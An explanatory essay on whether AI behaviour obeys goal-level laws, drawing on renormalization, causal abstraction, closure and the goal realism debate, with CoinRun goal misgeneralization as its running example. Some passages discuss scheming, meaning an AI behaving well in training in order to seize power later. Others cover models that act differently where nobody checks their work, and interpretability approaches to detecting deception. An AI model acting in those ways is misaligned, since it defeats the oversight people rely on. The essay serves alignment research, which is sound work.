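An example with one weight partly explains the sharpness law. Suppose the loss depends on a weight w as (s/2)w², where s is the sharpness. A training step with step size η subtracts ηsw, so w becomes (1 − ηs)w. If s is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1 and every step overshoots by more than the last. In a real network, the overshooting pushes the weights toward flatter regions, which keeps the sharpness near 2/η. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness settles near 200. Experiments have found this pattern in three different architectures.

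These regularities are real, and none is stated in terms of circuits. But they are selected cases, and Simon and colleagues warn that most large-scale statistics of networks follow no simple, general law.

Physics-style theories also describe agreement between networks that goes beyond averages. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. When researchers gave the same starting noise to diffusion models with different architectures, the models produced nearly identical images. Networks' internal representations also tend to become more alike as the networks get larger and better, even when one handles images and another text. However, how alike they look depends on the measure of similarity, and nobody knows all the conditions under which they converge.

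### One curve for many sizes

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report the most precise case of a shared loss curve in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on chess games and on small images. The networks had about 10 million to 80 million weights, and each trained for roughly the time that gives the lowest loss for the computation spent.

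They then rescaled every loss curve by subtracting the part of the loss that no amount of training or size would remove, dividing the rest by its final value, and measuring time as a fraction of the whole run. The curves for all sizes fell on top of one another, much as the data for eight fluids did on Guggenheim's graph. When the step size shrank to zero by the end of training, the curves for different sizes differed less, for much of the run, than the curves for different random seeds at a single size.

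Part of this follows from the scaling law itself. With constants absorbed into the units, the loss after t training tokens in a network with p weights is approximately

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

The computation needed is proportional to t × p. Minimizing the loss for a fixed amount of computation gives μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν), so at the end of an optimal run the time term is r = ν/μ times the size term. At a fraction x of the run, the time term is x^(−μ) times larger than at the end. The rescaled loss is therefore

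(r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

and the size p has disappeared. This covers a constant step size. Qiu and colleagues use a model of the noise in training to explain why the collapse survives when the step size changes, although each schedule for changing it has its own curve.

The collapse also depends on how training time and step size scale with network size. For the chess models, the best training time grew as about the 1.02 power of size. When Qiu and colleagues used a power of 1.2, the curves separated. In simpler networks, keeping the same step size at every width also broke the collapse, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical. So networks can reach nearly the same final loss with measurably different loss curves.

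### Removing what the network cannot learn

To explain why details drop out, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, adapt the physicists' method of coarse-graining and rescaling. A network has no lattice to divide into blocks. Instead, they break up the network's output, as a function of its input, into a numbered list of patterns called *modes*, roughly as one can break up a sound into frequencies. Mode k has a number λₖ, which measures how readily the network learns it and falls off as k^(−1−α). If there are P training examples and the regularization (a restraint on fitting the examples too closely) has strength κ, the network on average learns this fraction of the mode:

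λₖ/(λₖ + κ/P)

The fraction is close to 1 for the easiest modes and close to 0 for the hardest. It falls to one half near mode (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)), where P is the number of examples. With α = 0.2 and κ of about 4, values from one of their simulations, this happens at about mode 100 for 1,000 examples and mode 56 for 500.

The method coarse-grains the modes beyond this boundary. Starting with the hardest, it averages over these unlearnable modes, rescales the rest, and tracks how the numbers in the remaining description change.

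The simplest case is an infinitely wide network, whose outputs vary from one training run to another according to a normal distribution. Physicists call this a *Gaussian process* and can calculate its learning curve, the loss as a function of the amount of data. Networks of finite width depart from this case, as do networks trained with a different measure of error. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent these departures with one extra term of strength U. Their universality result is that the effect of U on the learning curve fades as the data increase, so models with different values of U approach the same curve.

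With each step of coarse-graining, the irrelevant differences shrink in the case of universality in fluids, but here the extra term grows. With more data there are fewer unlearnable modes to remove, so the procedure stops sooner and the term grows less.

In one check, the researchers trained one system on 1,000 examples and another on 500, using the theory to choose the second system's κ and U. Although the systems differed in these three settings, their average errors matched on the large-scale modes they had in common.

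The approach to the common curve can be extremely slow. For α = 0.2 and a target whose modes fall off as described by β = 0.3, the main part of the loss falls as P^(−1/6) and the slowest correction as P^(−1/3). The correction therefore shrinks relative to the main part as P^(−1/6), so reducing its relative size tenfold takes a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections may be significant at any realistic amount of data.

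The result assumes that the networks are close to infinitely wide, the modes follow power laws, regularization is strong, and training includes random noise and continues until the distribution of the weights settles. The simulations also use this idealized system, and the comparison with real-world networks has not yet been made. Models share the curve when they have the same α and β, so different data can produce a different curve.

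The parallel with physics is incomplete even within those limits. The extra term has a range of growth rates instead of a single exponent y, and the theory has no counterpart to the fixed point that governs real fluids. Many theorists hope that finite networks are generally noisy approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the *Discretization Hypothesis* and note that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

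### Equal loss, different goals

An earlier application of the method, *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024), presents the universal behavior of networks as encouraging for efforts to make AI safer and more predictable. That seems right for the loss, but networks with the same loss have not necessarily learned the same thing, so they may not have the same goal.

The CoinRun agent is a counterexample to that step, since its training reward was the same for both candidate goals. CoinRun uses reinforcement learning, whereas Peraza Coppola and colleagues study fitting a target function, but the same difficulty arises there. Their basic equation contains only averages over the data distribution, so it does not distinguish between two functions that agree on all the data and disagree elsewhere. The difference between them is therefore missing from the theory before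 any coarse-graining.

Rare situations cause a similar problem. As an invented example, suppose two language models have an average loss of about 2 and behave alike except on one prompt in 100,000, where the second model's loss is higher by 10. Their average losses differ by 0.0001, or 0.005%, which ordinary variation between random seeds could easily hide. If those prompts are the ones where nobody is checking the model's work, the difference that matters most may count as irrelevant in a theory of the loss.

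A difference in loss doesn't imply a difference in goals either. Halfway through training, an agent may already head for the coin wherever it is but keep falling into pits. More training could then improve its score without changing its goal. Loss measures competence on a particular set of tasks, and a law about goals has to separate that competence from what the agent is trying to do.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues' approximation also predicts the same value for training error and test error. They hope a fuller theory will distinguish the two, but neither error measures performance on out-of-distribution inputs.

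The diffusion models are better evidence for shared dispositions than any loss curve, because their individual outputs agree. They show that training on the same data can make different architectures behave the same way even where the data allow other behavior. But the models were tested on the task they were trained for, starting from the usual kind of noise. Agreement on inputs unlike those in training would be stronger evidence.

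Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, and *mechanistic interpretability*, which looks for the features and circuits inside trained networks, to biology. They place a model's capabilities, personality and goals at a further level, which they call psychology, and they don't infer that networks with the same loss share goals. Mechanistic interpretability lies between learning mechanics and psychology, and they expect researchers to need all three.

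This arrangement leaves room for the modest autonomy that Loewer described, though Simon and colleagues don't claim that the psychology of models will have laws. They give a reason to expect difficulty even one level down, in mechanistic interpretability, which is still largely qualitative because functions that are meaningful to people are hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels, and a formula for "misleads the user" looks no easier to write.

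### Choosing another quantity

Defenders of the physics approach can reply that renormalization doesn't require the large-scale quantity to be the loss. Physicists choose what to predict, and AI researchers can do the same. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) build a research program for AI safety on this idea in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*.

The proposed method starts with a network's features, a scale for ordering them from coarse to fine, and one or more *observables*, which are measurable quantities that a simpler description of the network must preserve to within a stated error. An observable could be accuracy at predicting text or a test of some behavior that matters for safety. The method should produce a smaller set of features, a ranking of their relevance, and a limit on how much the discarded features can affect each observable.

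They call the property that makes this possible *separation of scales*. If a is the network's internal state, X the observable and δ a change confined to the discarded features, a strong version would be

|X(a + δ) − X(a)| ≤ ε for every such δ

This claim is much harder to establish than one about averages because it must hold in every case. Imagine 1,000 discarded features, each able to shift X by 0.001. If their effects are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, together they typically shift X by about 0.03. If they all shift X in the same direction, the total is 1. An attacker might look for such an alignment, and training could also produce one by accident.

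On this account, relevance always depends on the scale and the observable. In CoinRun, a signal for the coin's position could be irrelevant to an agent's score on the original levels but highly relevant to its path once the coin has moved. So the defenders are right that loss is the wrong observable for detecting goals, and researchers can choose a better one.

Results for the average loss don't automatically hold for other observables, though. Peraza Coppola and colleagues' equations do give an average prediction for any single input, including an unusual one, but a mode that hardly affects the average loss may have a large effect on the prediction for that input. Someone would have to show separately that the differences between networks fade for that input, and how much data this takes.

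Coarse-graining also requires a measure of which parts are close together, and a network has no obvious counterpart to neighboring spins. Greenspan and colleagues consider several substitutes, such as the distance between words in a text or how similarly a network processes two inputs. In diffusion models, the amount of noise provides a fairly natural scale, from overall composition down to fine texture. Researchers have not yet found a natural scale for most networks. A bad measure of closeness could produce a description that isn't simpler, because everything in it interacts with everything else.

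Existing tools show why this is hard. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long learned list. When researchers make the list longer, a feature for scientists may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. This resembles increasing the magnification, but the levels of detail may come from the tool rather than the network.

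A variable can shrink under coarse-graining and still decisively affect large-scale behavior, so leaving it out gives the wrong answer. Physicists call this *dangerous irrelevance*. A rarely active signal that switches an agent from one goal to another might be an example. Greenspan and colleagues treat dangerous irrelevance as a reason to choose observables carefully. Researchers must therefore have some idea of the behavior they are worried about before they simplify.

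Choosing an observable is easy for an agent that goes right, because researchers can measure its direction of travel, but it is much harder for deception. The program's proponents have left open whether such an abstract notion emerges at any scale of a network's description, and whether renormalization could reliably detect it if it did. A researcher could count a model's false statements, but some may be mistakes, and distinguishing mistakes from deception already requires a theory of what the model believes and wants.

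Most of the program is also unfinished. Greenspan and colleagues call for a toy model in which the right coarse-graining is known in advance, and for a general tool that would work on real networks. They don't assume that universality will hold, and they see no fundamental reason why networks must have the fixed points that would produce it.

Separation of scales in one agent would support a law about that agent, even if its circuits were unusual. For a law about many agents, researchers could use the direction an agent travels when the coin is moved as the observable, find what controls that direction in each agent, and compare the results across seeds and architectures. If the same few quantities controlled the direction every time, and a calculation showed why the other details made no difference, that would be a universality result about something close to a goal.

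## When a higher-level description is complete in itself: closure and causal abstraction

A researcher who has found a few quantities that seem to control an agent's direction still has to check that they are enough. A higher-level description has *closure* if its variables predict their own future values as well as they would with lower-level detail added. A simple model is a *causal abstraction* of a network if corresponding interventions on the two give matching results. Both definitions are exact, and researchers can test small systems against them.

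### Programs and the machines that run them

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares a self-contained level of description to software. When a computer runs the line c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on which transistors store them or what the electrons in those transistors are doing. Programmers can therefore predict and control c without knowing any electronics. Rosas and colleagues ask when a system that nobody designed, such as a brain, has a level that works the same way.

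The framework describes one process in two ways. X is the series of fully detailed micro-states, and Z is the series of macro-states, which a fixed rule computes from X. For gas in a box with two chambers, X might record which chamber each molecule is in, and Z only how many molecules are in the left one. X and Z each have a simplest machine that could generate them. Two histories lead to the same state of this machine whenever they give the same probabilities for everything that could come next.

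Z can be self-contained in three ways:

- *Informational closure*: the past of Z predicts the future of Z as well as the past of X does. In symbols, I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
- *Causal closure*: the differences between micro-histories that matter to the future of Z all show up as differences in the history of Z. Anyone who wants to steer Z can do it by setting Z, without adjusting finer details.
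- *Computational closure*: merging some states of the simplest machine for X gives the simplest machine for Z.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that either one implies computational closure if Z depends only on the current micro-state. The reverse does not hold. They add that the word "causal" is justified only if X includes everything relevant. A network playing a simulated game comes much closer to meeting this condition than a brain does, because researchers can record every pixel and every activation.

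Closure also gives a way to define a level. In *Emergence*, a review covering physics, biology and the social sciences, McKenzie (2025) counts a level as well defined if it has closure.

### Three states

Suppose a system is always in one of three micro-states, a, b or c, and a coarser description groups a and b together. If a and b each move to c with probability 0.3, the grouping is closed. Someone who knows only that the system is in the group can predict whether it will leave at the next step as well as someone who knows its exact micro-state. Closure requires only that p(c|a) = p(c|b), so a and b can still differ in other ways. For example, a might usually turn into b, while b usually stays as it is.

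Now suppose that the probabilities are 0.3 from a and 0.6 from b, and that a and b never turn into each other. Predicting the group's future then requires knowing the micro-state:

| | Both probabilities 0.3 | 0.3 from a, 0.6 from b |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in the group for two steps, starting from a | 49% | 49% |
| Chance of staying in the group for two steps, starting from b | 49% | 16% |

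If a and b are equally common at the start, a system in the group leaves with an average probability of 0.45, which is wrong for both a and b. This probability also changes over time. Systems in b tend to leave earlier, so a system that has stayed for one step is probably in a, and its probability of leaving at the next step falls to 0.41.

The failure of closure looks small when averaged. Learning the micro-state reduces the initial uncertainty about whether the system will leave at the next step only from 0.99 bits to 0.93 bits, even though b is twice as likely to leave as a. A researcher who checks only the average improvement in prediction could easily decide that the extra detail doesn't matter.

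Closure amounts to Woodward's conditional irrelevance for a process that unfolds over time, because once the group is given, whether the system is in a or b makes no difference to the group's future. If a and b are two mechanisms for the same goal, the unequal probabilities correspond to the case of the coin-seeking network that failed when the others succeeded.

### Closed but useless, and useful but not closed

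Some descriptions are closed for uninteresting reasons. Rosas and colleagues point out that constant quantities and pure noise are both closed. A trained agent's weights are fixed, so its goal presumably is too. We can then predict that it will have the same goal tomorrow without examining its circuits, but this doesn't predict how it will behave.

A useful description of the CoinRun agent would have to include its goal, its moves, and the positions of the character, the coin and the obstacles. The description would be closed if, given these, the activations did not help to predict the next move. Researchers could train one predictor on the higher-level variables and another on the same variables plus the activations, then compare them on new levels. The activations would probably help to predict the moves of the agent that got stuck to the left of some monsters.

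A record of the higher level alone can't establish causal closure. In an example that Rosas and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a system has four micro-states, with 1 and 2 forming group A and 3 and 4 forming group B. From state 1 or 3 it always moves to A, and from 2 or 4 to B, landing on either state in the group with equal probability. If it starts in a random state, the sequence of A's and B's is exactly like fair coin flips. The simplest machine for coin flips has one state, so the grouping is computationally closed. But anyone who knows the micro-state can predict the next group with certainty, so causal closure fails completely. Similarly, a law that an agent reaches the coin in half of all levels of some kind could be perfectly accurate even if the agent's circuits determined the outcome of each level in advance.

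### A network with a closed level

Rosas and colleagues give one example of a closed level in a neural network. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory whose neurons are either on (1) or off (−1). It tends to settle into whichever stored pattern its current state most resembles. At each step, the chance that neuron j is on depends only on its input, hⱼ, which adds up the states of the other neurons multiplied by the weights. If p^μ is the stored pattern number μ and there are n neurons, the weight between neurons i and j is

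wᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σ_μ pᵢ^μ pⱼ^μ

For the higher-level description, let Z^μ be the overlap between the network's current state and pattern μ. It is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the exact opposite and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Putting the weights into the formula for the input gives

hⱼ = Σ_μ pⱼ^μ Z^μ

In a network of 1,000 neurons that stores five patterns, the five overlaps determine the probability that each neuron will be on at the next step, and therefore the probabilities of the next overlaps. Once the current overlaps are known, the states of individual neurons aren't needed to calculate these probabilities. Two combinations of neuron states with the same overlaps are different realizers of the same stage in recalling a memory.

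The level is closed because the formula for the weights builds the patterns into every connection. Ordinary training provides no such formula. Rosas and colleagues also warn that groupings whose states follow simple step-by-step rules of their own are rare, and that the simplest machines for large systems are hard to estimate from data.

But the fact that a full lower-level account is hard to give is no evidence that a higher level is closed. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that the company's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to get. The shift was a practical choice about research, and it leaves open whether the missing details affect what models do.

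### Testing a guess about the higher level

Researchers can propose an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out, instead of searching for a closed level. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out a general theory of such tests. An *alignment* assigns each variable in the algorithm its own set of neurons and a rule for reading the variable's value from their activations. It leaves out neurons that match no variable.

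The algorithm abstracts the network if two procedures always give the same result. In one, researchers change something in the network, run it and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms. In the other, they translate the change first, make it in the algorithm and run that instead. In symbols,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, H is the algorithm, ω translates interventions and τ translates states.

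The usual experiment is an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations aligned with a variable.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs match.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (Y1) and whether the second pair matches (Y2), then answers "true" if Y1 and Y2 agree. Suppose the base input has two pentagons as its first pair and a triangle and a square as its second. Y1 is true and Y2 is false, so the answer is "false". Suppose the source input's first pair is a square and a pentagon, so its Y1 is false. If the researchers copy only Y1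 from the source, both variables are now false and the answer should change to "true". If the network computes Y1 in the aligned neurons, its answer will also change when the researchers copy those neurons' values from the source.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the outputs match. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for which the outputs match in every combination. The theory also allows other scores, such as the size of the worst mismatch, which would detect rare failures better.

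Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neurons. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report that earlier researchers working on this task found no match between the algorithm and sets of individual neurons in a trained network, but did find one after rotating a layer's activations so that each new axis was a mixture of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore propose that a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm abstracts some reversible redescription of the network, a principle they call "No Computation without Abstraction".

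### What a goal variable would look like

A simple higher-level model of agents in a game like CoinRun could have three variables:

- G, the goal, which is either "coin" or "right";
- T, the target, which is the coin's position if G is "coin" and the right-hand end of the level if G is "right";
- M, the move, which is a step toward T that avoids obstacles.

G is the hardest of the three to test. An interchange intervention can only copy values that occur on some input, and a single CoinRun agent presumably has the same goal on every screen. Researchers can still copy the activations that they think encode T. If the agent's target is the coin, copying from a level where the coin is elsewhere should redirect it:

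| Base level | Source level | Prediction if G is "coin" | Prediction if G is "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin to the right | Coin to the left | Turns left | Keeps going right |
| Coin to the left | Coin to the right | Goes right instead of left | Keeps going right |
| Ordinary training level | Another training level | Keeps going right | Keeps going right |

Swaps between ordinary training levels would give both models a perfect score. Looking inside the agent doesn't remove the ambiguity about its goal if researchers use only the inputs that created the ambiguity.

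To test G itself, researchers need an agent that can pursue either goal, perhaps one that reads an instruction at the start of the level. They could run it with the instruction "right", copy the activations aligned with G into a run with the instruction "coin", and see whether the character ignores the coin but still avoids the pits. Sen Sharma and colleagues did a similar experiment when they copied the encoding of a programming step from a Python program into a C++ one, though the encoding concerned the next step of a task rather than a lasting goal.

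### One small network, thousands of explanations

A successful test shows that an algorithm fits, but other algorithms might fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many do. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

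The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each of their neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 explanations in all. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

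As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal alignment. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

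These counts treat two explanations as incompatible if they use different algorithms, or if they put the same algorithm in different neurons. A law about goals doesn't mention neurons, so much of this incompatibility is harmless to it. If every alignment that fits an agent implies that it heads for the coin, the law doesn't depend on which alignment is right. The incompatibility is harmful when the explanations make the same predictions for every tested input but different ones for new inputs, as "go right" and "go to the wall" do. XOR has only four inputs, apart from a little added noise, so the experiment shows how many explanations can fit but not how often their predictions would differ in a new situation.

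### Maps that do the work themselves

The number of possible explanations also depends on how freely researchers may redescribe the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, any network can be matched to any algorithm with the same outputs if there are no limits on the redescription.

One of these conditions is that different inputs produce different activations. A layer that meets it keeps all the information in the input, so a complicated enough map can calculate any variable from that layer, whether or not the network does. Another condition is, roughly, that suitable activations can produce any output. The map can then turn every swap into activations that lead to the required answer. If a CoinRun agent met the conditions and played the training levels as both the coin-seeking and the go-right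 algorithms would, one map would show it seeking the coin and another would show it going right.

Experiments suggest that the problem is real. Sutter and colleagues applied flexible maps to untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" with the right name, and the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Flexible maps also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task. As training progressed, however, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map gives some information about what a network has learned.

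The dilemma in the title is about how complex a map to allow. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which rule out these tricks but could miss information that a network stores in another form. If they allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to decide how much added complexity a better score justifies.

Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to an older dispute, in which Putnam and John Searle argued that on simple accounts of computation, almost anything implements almost any program. They are inclined to say that even a contrived map is enough for implementation, because researchers can use it to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they accept that it is not enough for predicting behavior that nobody has yet observed. That concession matters more for goal-level laws than the definition of implementation does, because a map that fits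 only past behavior can't support a law about new levels.

### Inputs that always occur together

Even a simple map can mislead if two features of the input never vary separately. In a hypothetical variant of CoinRun, the exit can be at either end of the level, and the coin is beside the exit in every training level. The agent has an internal signal for the exit's location and moves toward the exit. A researcher notices that the signal always matches the coin's location and labels the signal "where the coin is".

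The researcher then copies the signal from a level with the coin on the left into a level with the coin on the right. The agent turns left, as the label implies. Every other swap between training levels works too, so the coin model scores 100%, although the agent has never used the coin. The label fails only when someone puts the coin and the exit at opposite ends. The signal does cause the agent's moves, but the label is wrong about which feature of the level controls the signal. To find that mistake, the researcher has to change the level rather than the signal.

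### Narrowing the choice

Researchers who use causal abstraction should therefore say which inputs an explanation covers, and include inputs that separate features that could be mistaken for each other. Other remedies limit the explanations themselves.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone will determine which explanation to choose, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for using one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. They also found that training a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations that fitted. If the same holds for larger networks, an agent that has learned to do many things may be easier to interpret than one that has learned only to collect coins.

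Researchers could also give up on finding a single explanation and ask only for one that predicts and controls behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that a network has one true underlying explanation, and that a faithful account must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. This standard may not be strict enough to select one explanation, because the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network already had to agree with the activations of each neuron they covered.

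Some evidence favors linear maps. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, as of 2025 nobody had found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map, although some small networks do store sequences nonlinearly. They also cite experiments in which Jing Huang and colleagues used linear maps to find the variables behind a language model's answers, then predicted how well the model would do on altered versions of the task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price fell between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The model tended to answer correctly when it applied the same algorithm to the new input.

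Following Sutter and colleagues' work with random networks, researchers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map does equally well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced. For the coin agent, they could then choose the map for T using one set of levels and test the same map on others where the coin, the wall and the right-hand end are in different places.

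## Whether a network has a goal for a law to mention

Moving the coin shows where an agent heads, and swapping activations shows which signals send it there. Someone could accept this evidence and still deny that the agent has a goal. The agent might have many habits that usually lead it the same way, which an observer calls a "goal". A goal-level law would then only summarize the behavior those habits have produced so far, so nobody should rely on it in a new situation.

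Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, named the two sides of this dispute. According to *goal realism*, goals are fundamental to explaining behavior, and a system behaves as it does because of its goal. According to *goal reductionism*, which Belrose and Pope accept, talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behavior. On this view, a network learns many heuristics (rules of thumb), each active in certain contexts, and people may or may not describe the result as a goal.

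Belrose and Pope were responding to a worry about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that a great many goals could lead an AI to scheme, whereas few would make it value good behavior for its own sake. Belrose and Pope answer that the same kind of counting would imply that networks never generalize, because far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both. A defender could reply that counting works for goals but not for behavior, since goals explain behavior, so Belrose and Pope also attack goal realism.

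### Goal slots

Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* describes the arrangement that would suit a realist best. In it, the network has a *goal slot*, which holds a description of what to bring about, and a separate engine that works out how. If the contents of the slot change, the same engine pursues the new goal.

Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces anything like this. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling separately trained modules. They also quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient because the system has to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it is useful for another, and can't take shortcuts that suit only one task.

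This argument is empirical, and it gives good reason not to expect a slot that accepts arbitrary goals. But a network trained as a whole can end up with distinct parts, just as evolution shaped whole organisms that have separate hearts and livers. An agent could also represent one fixed goal in a distinct place without being able to pursue any other.

A maze-solving network falls between the two pictures. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels (groups of activations) that track where the cheese is, and they could steer the network by changing a single activation. The network pursued several goals depending on the context, and they describe these goals as redundant, distributed and retargetable. So Belrose and Pope seem right that there is no single slot for a goal, but the network does contain signals for a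 target that affect where it goes.

### The hospital planner

Suppose a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation. A classifier estimates the odds that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope argue that this does not make "minimize the odds of a lawsuit" the goal of the whole system, because the system's behavior also depends on which plans the language model tends to generate.

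Suppose one proposal in 10,000 (an invented figure) is absurd, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating, and the classifier gives these plans its lowest estimates. With N = 10, an absurd plan turns up about 0.1% of the time, and the hospital mostly gets cautious surgery. With N = 100,000, one turns up more than 99.99% of the time, and almost nobody has an operation, even though the inner objective is the same.

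Belrose and Pope expect more search to produce more plans of this sort, rather than cunning ones such as blackmailing the administrators into canceling all surgery, because blackmail is not what most sharply separates safe plans from risky ones in the classifier's training data. Researchers could test this prediction about classifiers.

The example shows that finding an objective inside a system is not enough to predict what the system will do. It is less damaging to goal-level laws, because they mention abilities as well as goals, and the range of plans a system can come up with is one of its abilities. "It picks whichever proposed plan the classifier rates lowest" is true for every N. The mistake is to equate "rated lowest" with "least likely to end in a lawsuit". A researcher might make the same mistake by labeling a signal for the exit "where the coin is".

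### Flies and black dots

Fodor, who defended the laws of the special sciences, was also a realist about goals. In *Against Darwinism*, he discusses a frog that snaps at flies and asks whether evolution selected it for catching flies or for catching small black dots. In the frog's surroundings, small black dots in the air are nearly always flies, so each snap brings in the same food either way, and the difference never affected a frog's survival. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about what the frog was after, and concluded that the theory of natural selection was in trouble.

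Belrose and Pope follow Rosenberg in concluding the opposite, that goals with perfectly precise contents don't exist. Evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet. Belrose and Pope say such systems are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

This leaves out what the system is disposed to do. The coin agent's training was consistent with two goals, but the agent acted on only one when the coin moved. An experimenter could test the frog similarly by sending black pellets past it. Some questions would remain after every possible test, such as whether the frog is after flies or anything exactly like a fly. A law about frogs can ignore these questions because its predictions are the same either way.

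An imprecise goal can still be harmful. A powerful system whose goal was indeterminate between flies and black dots could go to extreme lengths to make more things that are both.

### The part that depends on exclusion

Belrose and Pope also claim more generally that an AI has no true underlying goal because it simply has heuristics. This follows only if the heuristics leave nothing for a goal to explain. That is Kim's exclusion premise again, and it would eliminate the heuristics too, just as it would eliminate circuits. Their remark that the physical world has no room for goals with precise contents would also rule out too much. No exact number of atoms has to split before an event counts as a nuclear explosion, but explosions are real and have predictable effects.

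They also offer supervenience as a sign that behavior is the lower level. An agent's goal, they say, can't change unless the agent's behavior changes in some possible situation, so goals supervene on behavior. They admit that this isn't conclusive, since a reductionist could reduce goals directly to brain states. Supervenience also doesn't settle which level explains the other. Whether someone carries a virus can't change unless the result of some possible test changes, but the virus explains the results, not the reverse.

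Reductionism attracts Belrose and Pope because it turns questions about goals into questions about behavior that people can observe in the training data. This should work well when the data show the relevant behavior. But their supervenience argument concerns behavior in *every* possible situation, and the training data cover only some of those. They list as an open question which learned patterns will become more influential in out-of-distribution situations, and a goal-level law would have to answer it.

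### What "trying to win" predicts

Critics of the essay give the example of a chess-playing AI. An observer could list everything it has done so far, or say that it is trying to win. Suppose it has never promoted a pawn to a knight, since a queen is usually worth more, and then reaches a position where a knight is best. The list gives no reason to expect a knight, but "it is trying to win" predicts one.

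Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran a related test in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a network with about 270 million weights to copy the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program. They removed positions that arise only through promotion, such as those with three white queens, from the training data. They then tested the network on puzzles with such positions, where usually only one move is good. Its move matched Stockfish's 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% for familiar kinds of puzzle.

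It did worse on other tests:

- In positions from real games with too many pieces of one type, it chose Stockfish's preferred move about 30% of the time, compared with 56% in familiar positions.
- On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it did so 2% of the time, although 90% of its moves were legal.
- In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, it came fifth of six in a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess it came third.
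- In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything, it came last.

Horde is weak evidence about the network's goal, because the network's input describes only the current position and doesn't indicate that the rules for winning have changed.

The puzzle results are hard to explain if the network has only memorized positions. But Belrose and Pope say that networks learn heuristics rather than lists of positions, and a heuristic like "take undefended pieces" also works on a board with three queens. A better test would use positions in which the usual heuristics lead to a losing move and a player has to look ahead to find the right one.

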